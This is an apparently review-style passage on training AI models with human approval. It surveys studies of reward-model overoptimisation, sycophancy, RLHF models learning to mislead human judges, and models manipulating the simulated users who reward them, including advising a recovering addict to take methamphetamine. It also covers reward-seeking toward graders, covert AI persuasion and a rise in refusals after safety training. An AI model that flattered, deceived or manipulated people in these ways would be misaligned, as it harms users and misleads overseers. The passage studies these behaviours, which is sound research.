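The best defence of preferences begins with the fact that developers can observe them, whereas nobody can read a person's values directly. Halpern and colleagues also note that people are much better at recognising acceptable behaviour than at writing rules for it. The teacher in the email example might never have thought to write a rule about family emergencies, but would have recognised the refusal as wrong.

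Relying on preferences also protects people from others who claim to know what is good for them. Someone who wants a blunt answer, or wants to back a friend's restaurant despite the risk, doesn't have to justify this to an AI company. Kazeev and Phan partly accept this, since they say the user's goal determines which outcome counts as success. A plan that loses money may still succeed if the user's aim was to help a friend, and the developer can learn that aim only from the user.

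Counting votes equally also keeps people from gaining influence by exaggerating how much they care. If strong feelings counted for more, the 40% who lose 5 units could claim to lose 500. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, even though their own example shows how ignoring strong preferences can hurt a minority.

The alternatives all need someone to choose the standard. Kazeev and Phan's limits would rule out helping with bribes even in places where people regard bribery as normal. Many people would welcome that, but Kazeev and Phan recognise the objections that such limits reflect a particular culture and lack democratic approval. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let the people affected negotiate the standards, which is fairer than leaving the decision to a company. But those people will disagree too, and some will have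 much more at stake than others. If they can't agree, they will need a rule for combining their judgements.

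## Experiments on models trained for human approval

Training on human approval pushes a model to raise a score based on people's judgements, whatever rule the developer uses to combine them. To test whether the model's answers also improve, researchers need a separate way to tell what a good answer is. They have replaced the human judge with a program, asked questions with known answers, or simulated users whose interests they chose themselves. These methods make the true goal measurable, but they also make the experiment less like a conversation with a real user.

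### Replacing the judge with a program

Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the gold model's comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers to score highly on one of the smaller models and tracked the gold model's scores for those answers.

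The gold score rose and then fell, as Goodhart's law would suggest. If d is the square root of the drift from the starting model, two formulas describe the curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

Each method has its own α and β. α sets how steeply the true score climbs at the start, and β sets how quickly the smaller model's errors reduce the gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at exactly half the distance at which its gain falls back to zero, and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at about 37% of the corresponding distance. The smaller model's score keeps climbing past the peak, so a developer who watches only that score can't tell that the true score is falling.

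The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for batches of up to 1,000 answers, and it held for batches of up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning reached a higher peak true score than best-of-n. Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The RLHF penalty for drifting from the original model worked no better than stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

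They also estimated how much fresh feedback helps. Suppose a developer pauses training k times to collect new comparisons of the model's current answers and train a new reward model. If α and β stay the same, the final gold score rises by βd ln k. At the distance d where the gold score would peak with a single round, ten rounds would give about 3.3 times the gain. The team derived this formula but did not test it, and it must fail for very large k. It is consistent with a result from Christiano and colleagues, whose Pong agent went wrong when all the comparisons were collected at the start.

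Later work found the same rise and fall in methods that train a model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) treated GPT-4's verdicts as the truth and found that the reinforcement learning formula fit the results well. A quadratic in d fit about equally well, so the curve's exact shape matters less than the fall.

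Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can pay for. In a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve, they prove that the gain can grow no faster than roughly

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted drift. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so allowing more drift is useless, and possibly harmful, unless the number of comparisons grows enormously. They checked this with a 70-billion-parameter judge and reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The best true score followed the square root of log M closely. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well,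 so the data rule out rapid growth more firmly than they establish the formula.

These experiments define the judge as correct, so they measure the damage from copying a judge imperfectly but not the damage from a judge who picks the wrong answer.

### Does feedback teach flattery?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) studied judges who pick wrong answers. It tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27%.

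All five assistants had learned from human feedback, so the team examined the feedback. GPT-4 compared 15,000 pairs of responses from a public Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model using these features correctly predicted the rater's choice in 71.3% of unseen pairs. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen.

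The team then tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the persuasive answers, which were the best of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that explained the user's error usually scored higher than the persuasive answers, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These workers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so their errors came from being unable to tell which answer was right, not from liking answers that agreed with them.

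Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased one of those and a third kind. The clearest result was that the same reward model consistently selected less sycophantic answers when the researchers showed it a conversation in which the user first asked for truthful ones. Developers may therefore be able to reduce sycophancy without collecting new votes, by changing the request in the conversations that the reward model scores.

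Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, which suggests that some of its sycophancy came from earlier training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had published copies from each stage of training. It tested whether the models dropped correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, and protected users' self-image when giving advice.

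Models that had learned to imitate example answers already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they would show after preference training. On the advice test, Tülu 3 scored 47.5% after learning only to predict text, 74.5% after imitation and 73.7% after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. OLMo 3's largest increase in echoing opinions, 11.7 points, came after preference training, when it was trained with rewards from automatic tests of correctness, so removing human judgments from training is evidently not enough to remove sycophancy.

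This is good evidence that preference training did not cause most of the sycophancy in these models. It is weaker evidence about human approval in general, because larger models that had themselves been through preference training wrote much of the text that the small ones imitated. The small models may have learned sycophancy from that text. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but could not trace it because the larger models' training records are secret. They also found that in all three families, the preferred answers in the training data matched the models' internal pattern for sycophancy more closely than the rejected answers did.

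Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always sycophantic. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim needed correction. They used an AI grader to compare preferred and rejected responses in three public collections of human judgements.

| Source of judgements | Preferred response agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
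|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (Anthropic's dataset) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Arena voters | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right, and the collections differed most where the user was wrong. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable response won more often on Arena, by 23 points, but lost slightly more often in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Arena voters pick what they personally like, while the other annotators were thinking about values. That is plausible, but the people, prompts and instructions all differed, so the comparison can't show which caused the difference. The team also didn't train a model on any of the three collections. A margin of a few points can still matter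 if a developer selects on it repeatedly, as Meta did with its chat characters.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with an AI judge that followed written grading instructions. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and used instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each one. The instructions emphasising social harmony, written by another AI model, told the judge to reward avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the values were emphasised, 36.9% when they were suppressed and 37.9% under neutral instructions. Suppressing the values therefore reduced this sycophancy by only about one percentage point compared with neutral instructions, though the gap between emphasis and suppression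 was still widening when training stopped. With 20 values picked at random, emphasis sometimes raised sycophancy and sometimes lowered it.

Placing a short profile of the user before the question had a larger effect, without any training. Across 14 models, it raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, and by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. Raters who compare answers to questions without user profiles would not see this effect, so a model could do well in their comparisons and still flatter people whose details it has stored.

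### Convincing people who can't check the answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested RLHF on tasks where answers are hard to check. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers each had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked and could run it on their own tests. People earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

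For the reading task, the team tried two reward models, one trained on Arena votes and one on people's verdicts on similar arguments. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for the programming task. People in a pilot study mostly relied on a couple of simple tests, so the team rewarded the model when its programs passed the two simplest tests available.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers people accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
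|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF hardly made the models' answers more correct. In the reading task, the models got better at inventing or selecting evidence and at arguing consistently for the wrong choice. Their wrong programs became harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, which the programs often passed. The students spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF (558 seconds, compared with 540), so they had not become lazier.

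When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This control shows that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself. It also helps answer the objection that nobody can read a passage of about 5,000 tokens in three minutes. The time limit probably made people easier to fool, but it was the same before and after training. The judgments used to train the second reward model came from people with no time limit, so giving raters more time would not necessarily have solved the problem.

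The models had only about 7 billion parameters each, and the programming experiment used an imitation of human checking instead of human votes. The results also provide little evidence about what the models were aiming at. Wen and colleagues tried a probe that almost perfectly detects flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but the probe did little better than chance on their own models. The misleading answers may not have involved anything like an intention to mislead, or the probe may have missed it.

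### Simulated users, customers and voters

Giving raters more knowledge would not help if the users themselves reward harmful answers. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from users simulated by another language model. The model learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through. In simulated therapy sessions, it encouraged harmful habits in users who wanted permission for them. It advised one fictional recovering addict to take a small dose of methamphetamine to get through the week.

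Even when only 2% of the users rewarded such behaviour, the model learned to recognise them from the conversation and manipulated them, while treating everyone else properly. A developer who checked 100 random conversations would have about a 13% chance of seeing none of these users, and an average satisfaction score would hardly reveal the harm. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter the training conversations, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

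The experiment shows that training can teach a model to find the users who reward manipulation. The researchers decided in advance which users would do so, so the results don't measure how common such users are in real life. Choosing among finished versions of a model would be much less likely to produce such precise targeting, because it can't create new behaviour.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models to write competing sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, using simulated audiences to choose the winners. In sales, a 6.3% increase in purchases came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This last figure means that disinformation nearly tripled, not that most posts contained it.

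The models became less honest even though they were instructed to stay truthful. This supports Hendrycks's argument that competition can reward harmful traits even when no one wants them. But language models played the customers and voters, and they may be persuaded by different things than people are. The simulated audience also judged each text only once and faced no consequences for its choice, while a real shop's returning customers may stop buying if it deceives them.

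### Learning to please the grader

A model can become misleading because misleading phrases happen to score well, or because it infers what its grader prefers and produces that, which is called reward-seeking. The two kinds of model can behave the same way during training, then differently when the grader changes or is removed.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark et al., 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which side it followed. Later versions sided more with the grader. This is more direct evidence about the model's aims than a sycophancy test provides, because the researchers controlled what the model believed each party wanted. However,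 the evidence comes from one run of one model, and it bears more on reinforcement learning in general than on human approval, because a grader can be a program as well as a person.

*Physics of RL*, an online essay, gives a toy model of how such a trend could arise. It divides an AI's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. The first kind becomes more common if it scores higher at the start, or if the AI improves at it fast enough to catch up. Skill at either kind may also carry over from one task to another.

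Suppose training consists of 1,000 rounds, divided evenly among different kinds of task. Tricks that suit only one kind of task get 100 rounds of practice each if there are 10 kinds, but only one round each if there are 1,000. Reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader wants, gets 1,000 rounds in both cases if it carries over fully between tasks. More variety therefore reduces practice of the narrow tricks but not of the general habit. In the essay's simulations, enough variety led reward-seeking to prevail even when it was very rare at the start.

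That result depends on the toy model's assumptions that reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skill. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't improve the attempts that involve reasoning about reward, which the essay calls probably unrealistic. One commenter objected that reward-seeking should put a model at a disadvantage, since a model that has to learn the task anyway gains little by also studying its grader. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) has since provided a fuller mathematical framework. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many settings, such as reward-seeking.

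Like reward-seeking, arithmetic works in many settings, as another comment on the essay points out, and honesty or concern for the user might too. Varied training should favour whichever general habit scores best, and reward-seeking has an advantage over honesty only where the grader makes mistakes.

### Rewarding good behaviour directly

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, tested whether a good habit can spread in this way. The team replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with invented conversations in fields such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation tested one of 15 traits, including truthfulness, willingness to accept correction and caution about irreversible harm, and had its own grading criteria. In one, a user asks about a medical trial that the assistant cited earlier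 but the user can't find. The criteria reward the assistant for retracting the claim and penalise invented citations.

The team compared this model with one that had the same amount of training on the usual data alone. The new model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations of honesty, safety and health advice, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 points higher. After correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant. The new model did better on 14 of 16 evaluations built from real ChatGPT traffic or similar production data, though the average gain across the 16 was smaller, at 3.6 points.

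In a stricter test, all the new conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On one set of impossible programming tasks, which a model can pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. The health conversations didn't teach it about programming tests, so the training seems to have changed something more general than how it behaves in conversations about health.

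In the most informative control, the grader scored the same multi-field conversations for general helpfulness and following instructions. None of the ten evaluations in this comparison improved significantly, while seven did with the original criteria. The benefit therefore came from what the grader rewarded and not from exposure to difficult conversations.

Some of the improvement reflects greater caution. The new model refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations and 2.7% in everyday chats, compared with 13.2% and 1.5% for the ordinary model. But on questions both models answered, the new model still did better in 19 of 20 evaluations. Despite this caution, it also scored higher on tests of science and software engineering.

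Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried to undo the effect. When the models were told to play a bad medical adviser, the ordinary model's average score on health evaluations fell by 0.25 and the new model's fell by 0.12. Both responded about equally to instructions to be a careful adviser. In a second test, the team trained models to give bad medical advice, and the new model again worsened less, especially outside medicine. But the comparison model in this test had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so the difference may be due to the extra training itself rather than what it rewarded.

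### Why the results conflict

The OpenAI study and the experiments by Wen and by Williams all used reinforcement learning, so that cannot explain why models became more honest in the OpenAI study and less honest in the other two. The graders differed in what they knew. In the OpenAI study, the person or program that wrote a criterion about an unverifiable citation had already identified the problem in the conversation. Wen's readers had to find the problem themselves in three minutes, and Williams's experiments simulated users who did not want to find it.

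Graders can also use written criteria to judge advice without waiting for its consequences. They could require an assistant to mention the risk of losing one's savings in a friend's restaurant, whether or not the person asking wants to hear it. This makes the method practical, but whoever writes the criteria has to know what good advice contains, which is easier for a medical citation than for a question that nobody can yet answer. Sharma's truth-seeking judge and the Meta team's grading instructions worked on the same principle. The small effect in the Meta study suggests that general instructions may achieve much less than criteria written for each case.

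The experiments also used different comparisons. Yang and colleagues measured how much sycophancy preference training added to models that were already quite sycophantic, while Sharma and colleagues measured how much less sycophantic models would be with a better judge. Both findings can be true, because preference training can add little sycophancy and still fail to remove what a better judge would have removed. In simulations such as *Moloch's Bargain*, researchers can choose how strongly to reward dishonesty, whereas the preference data that Meta's team examined rewarded inappropriate agreement weakly or not at all.

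None of the OpenAI team's gains came from asking users which answer they liked. The control that rewarded general helpfulness, the closest thing in the study to ordinary approval, did not significantly improve the model or make it manipulative. The study is therefore strong evidence that reinforcement learning can spread good behaviour well beyond the training examples, but it only weakly suggests that training on user votes would do the same.

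It also doesn't show what the improved model was aiming at. A model that cares about honesty and a model that has learned that graders reward honesty would both do well on most of the 53 evaluations. The results on real traffic make it less likely that the model was just recognising artificial tests, but a model seeking reward could behave well there too. Højmark's method could help tell these two kinds of model apart. Researchers would teach the improved model that its grader now prefers reassuring falsehoods, then check whether it still tells users the truth.

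## Studies of people: does approval track benefit?

A simulated user rewards whatever the researchers programmed it to reward. To find out whether real people reward what is good for them, researchers have to let people use AI models, record their ratings, and separately measure how the conversations affected them.

### Advice that takes the user's side

The best-known experiments of this kind are about personal quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by comparing 11 leading models with people, and found that the models endorsed what an advice-seeker had done 49% more often. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the author to be in the wrong, the models sided with the author 51% of the time on average.

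The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had already reported two of them in a preprint with the same title. In the most realistic of the three, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two AI models. The researchers had set up one model to endorse the user's actions and the other to disapprove of them.

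People who talked to the endorsing model were about 1 point more convinced that they were in the right, on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship in other ways. They also rated its responses 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A developer who chose between the two models by quality ratings, trust or willingness to use the model again would have kept the one that left people less willing to repair the relationship.

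In the other two experiments, people imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute, and then read a single reply. The effects on their judgement were larger, with their ratings of how right they were rising by 62% and 43%. In one of these experiments, the researchers told some people that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People thought less of a reply when they believed an AI had written it, but it swayed them just as much.

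These results are strong evidence that people can prefer advice that makes them less self-critical, but weaker evidence that the advice harmed them. Cheng and colleagues asked for ambiguous conflicts in the live experiment, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The comparison model also disapproved of the user, and this criticism may explain part of the gap by making people more apologetic. The researchers did not include a neutral condition because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

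Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral model, which offered several perspectives without taking sides. In one experiment with 1,099 people, participants blamed the other party no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, after a single conversation with a sycophantic model than after one with the neutral model. The two teams asked different questions, so this doesn't contradict the earlier result, but it suggests that the choice of comparison matters a great deal.

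The two teams agree on approval. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people chat with three unlabeled models in random order, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and then pick the one they would most want to keep talking to. People chose the sycophantic model 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging model were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. In a separate experiment, 391 people rated the sycophantic model well above the neutral one for emotional support and validation, but no higher for practical advice and new perspectives. Feeling understood has some value in itself, but a developer can't tell from a single vote whether a model won by giving comfort or by giving good advice.

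### When flattery doesn't win

Other experiments have found that sycophancy lowers users' trust in a model. *Flattering to Deceive* (2024) studied 100 people, some of whom did a task with a model that agreed with false beliefs. Those participants relied on the model only 58% of the time and trusted it less by the end, whereas participants with an ordinary model came to trust it more.

Obvious flattery can also reduce trust. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (Sun, 2025) reports an experiment with 224 people that separately varied whether a model paid compliments and whether it changed its position to match the user's. People found a complimentary model less authentic and trusted it less when it changed its position, but they trusted a neutral-sounding model more when it did so. Votes may therefore discourage gushing while encouraging quiet agreement, which is harder for anyone, including the developer,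 to notice.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested whether people approve of a model more when it is more sycophantic than usual. They compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the ordinary model and three instructed to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary model 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. They then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions with one of the four versions, and 198 others to get feedback on emails they had written.

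People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but they rated neither sycophantic version significantly higher than the ordinary model. Only about 50 people used each version in each study, so the researchers could have missed a small preference. If the result holds, developers who follow people's ratings would move away from models that contradict users, but not very far towards outright flattery.

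These users disliked an assistant that challenged their opinions. This does not show that they disliked accuracy, because they never saw the test scores, and the question of whether governments should ban single-use plastics has no correct answer for them to reward. The objective version did not produce better emails, and people changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions, although those who used the objective one were more likely to become less confident. On these tasks, the researchers detected no extra benefit to users from the version they liked less.

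A model can also be agreeable without deferring to people. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) distinguishes deference from receptiveness, which means engaging seriously with what people think. When researchers rewrote advice to be more receptive, people rated it higher on average. The gain was large for comments written by people but only 0.13 points for those written by AI models, which were already much more receptive. So when voters pick a pleasant answer, at least some of what they reward is courtesy that is compatible with honesty.

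### Weeks of conversation

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people still liked a model after a month and whether it had done them any good, neither of which a single conversation can show. Researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute ran the trial with 2,028 British adults, who talked to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers could make the model more or less "relationship-seeking" by adjusting its internal activity. A relationship-seeking model joked, expressed feelings, talked about itself and acted as if it cared about the user.

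After the first conversation, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than versions adjusted to be cold and formal. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the formal ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful than the formal ones. A developer who tested the models for one day would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the warm versions later, but would have picked the same version as one who waited a month.

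The extra appeal did not measurably improve wellbeing. The estimated effect on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. Loneliness and social connection showed no clear effect either. Yet people who had used the warm versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and their desire for future AI companionship was about 6 points higher. The researchers compare this to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a formal one, one more person showed this pattern.

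People liked moderate warmth most, and the most effusive version put them off. The team also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had risen by almost 1 point a year on a ten-point scale, bringing the typical 2025 model fairly close to the level people liked most. Selection by approval would produce such a trend, but other changes in training could too. Sycophancy doesn't seem to have risen in the same way. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) rated models for flattery and for agreement with the user, and found no substantial upward trend in either.

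Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a longer trial, in which 1,364 Americans either discussed personal matters with an AI model every other day for three weeks or didn't use one. Compared with people who used the neutral model, those who used the sycophantic one became less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with other people. They were also almost as inclined to seek advice from the model as from friends and family. The difference in satisfaction is small and the measure was registered as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated. But throughout the trial, people found the sycophantic model more helpful and felt better after using it, so a developer looking only at their ratings would have seen no sign of a problem.

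Developers who select models by engagement measure minutes and return visits instead of ratings. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the trial than people who used it less, even after the researchers adjusted for how each person had started.

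The trial doesn't show that the extra use caused these problems, because people chose how long to chat, and someone who was becoming lonelier may have chatted more. The results for the voices, which the researchers did assign at random, are more reassuring. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4, but at the same level of use, the voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text users. These advantages faded among heavy users. They are also hard to interpret, because the voice changed how much people used the chatbot. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether people would have been better off without it.

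Average results can also hide people who benefit. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) followed 16 young adults who had chosen romantic relationships with AI companions. Participants reported better wellbeing, fewer symptoms of mental illness and new social skills, but also said that the relationship felt like a drug they couldn't quit and left them less interested in dating people. Such a small group of volunteers can't show how common either experience is, but it does show that one person can report both, which makes it hard to sum up a companion's effect in a single rating.

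### Can a model change its judges?

In these trials, using a model changed what some people wanted from it. If models can also change people's opinions, a model could in principle win approval by persuading the people who rate it instead of helping them.

AI models are persuasive when people agree to a debate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared them with paid volunteers, champion debaters and professional fundraisers across almost 19,000 conversations. On policy questions, the AI models moved people's agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, relative to a chat about something else, while elite debaters moved it by about 8. The models' advantage came from how much they said. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and when the researchers limited them to human speed and length, they made about 12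 and did no better than coached debaters.

True and false claims were about equally persuasive. People's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false, with a correlation of 0.05, and they felt they had learned just as much from false claims. This matters for preference judgements because someone voting on an unfamiliar topic is in much the same position. However, when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

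For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose assistant and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, the assistant began covertly arguing against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of covert arguing moved support for a specific proposal by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, although a broader measure of opinion showed a small effect. By contrast, one openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

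The assistant rarely had a chance to carry out its covert campaign. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of its conversations with these users, and 40% of the users never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had chosen the topic because it was easy to bring up and later added features to encourage talk about the economy. Users who did see the arguments barely changed their views, probably because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained case. Users targeted by the campaign were also slightly more likely than others to call the assistant biased, and less willing to go on using it or recommend it.

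Velez and colleagues took 437 user messages, generated a covert and an openly persuasive reply to each, and scored the replies with a publicly available reward model. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training on such scores would thus favour covert persuasion, which hardly works, over open persuasion, which does, at least for users who had asked about something else. This protection from persuasion doesn't extend to users who ask the model to make a case, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that people enjoyed their conversations with AI more when it could give information at full speed.

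Neither experiment measured whether AI changes people's standards for AI, the feedback loop that Kanwal and Tran describe. The trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest. A month with a warm model made people want more AI companionship but rate each conversation as less engaging. A company that chooses models by return visits could therefore increase the demand it is measuring, while one that chooses them by ratings would see the advantage of warmth shrink. Neither outcome has been tested over many versions of a model, because the trial lasted four weeks and its model didn't learn from its users.

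### Whose judgements count, and what people ask for

Researchers can also ask people what they value before showing them an answer. For PRISM, a survey published in 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues asked 1,500 English-speaking online workers from 75 countries to describe in a few sentences how an AI model should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale sorted the replies by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, appearing in 49% of replies, while most other values appeared in fewer than a quarter.

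People who used the word "truthfulness" often meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinions, and some wanted unpopular views. Respondents disagreed outright about whether AI should act like a person and how strictly it should refuse requests. Many also distinguished what a model should do by default from what it should do on request, a distinction that people can't express by choosing between two answers. The percentages are approximate because two people who coded the same replies agreed only moderately. Replies of about 40 words also leave out much that their writers care about, and the half who didn't mention truthfulness presumably still don't want to be lied to.

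Votes can also depend on who casts them, and Arena doesn't choose its voters. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) criticises it for relying on anonymous volunteers who may judge a model after very little interaction. The researchers work for Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, so they have a commercial interest in replacing volunteers with paid participants. Their project, HUMAINE, recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States by age, ethnicity and politics. Each person sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, then compared the models on four qualities and overall.

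Age divided people most. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places out of 28, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans under 35 but fifth among those aged 55 and over, and in Britain it fell from second to tenth. Many lower-ranked models had almost equal scores, so small differences could have moved them several places. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall and in the older groups, but a site whose voters are mostly young could rank several other models differently from one whose voters match the population.

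In HUMAINE, people called 65% of comparisons a tie on "trust, ethics and safety", but only 10% a tie when choosing an overall winner. The models may have been similar in this respect, or a few turns of conversation on a topic the user chose may have given people nothing to judge by. Either way, a short comparison seems to reveal little about truthfulness, which PRISM's respondents asked for more than anything else. When people still pick an overall winner, they are probably relying on qualities that are easier to see.

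### Harms that each design can miss

A one-session experiment measures approval in the same circumstances as a vote, so it is a good guide to which answers people will vote for. It can also detect an immediate change in judgement, as in the experiments on personal conflicts, but it can't show whether anybody's friendship ended as a result. The woman who asks about her friend's restaurant would finish such a study long before she knew whether the investment had made money.

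Trials that last several weeks can detect gradual changes, such as growing attachment, but mostly as averages across participants. With about 2,000 participants, Kirk and colleagues could rule out all but a very small average effect on emotional health. But a trial of that size would probably miss a serious harm that affects one user in 10,000, just as a developer's tests can miss a model's rare failures. Even if the trial included one person who was harmed, nobody could tell from a single case whether the model caused the harm.

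Survey respondents haven't yet been pleased or annoyed by a particular answer, so developers can use surveys to check what preference votes are rewarding. But it is easier to ask for truthfulness in a survey than in a conversation, where the truthful answer may be that the user is wrong.

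## What the public leaderboard's records show

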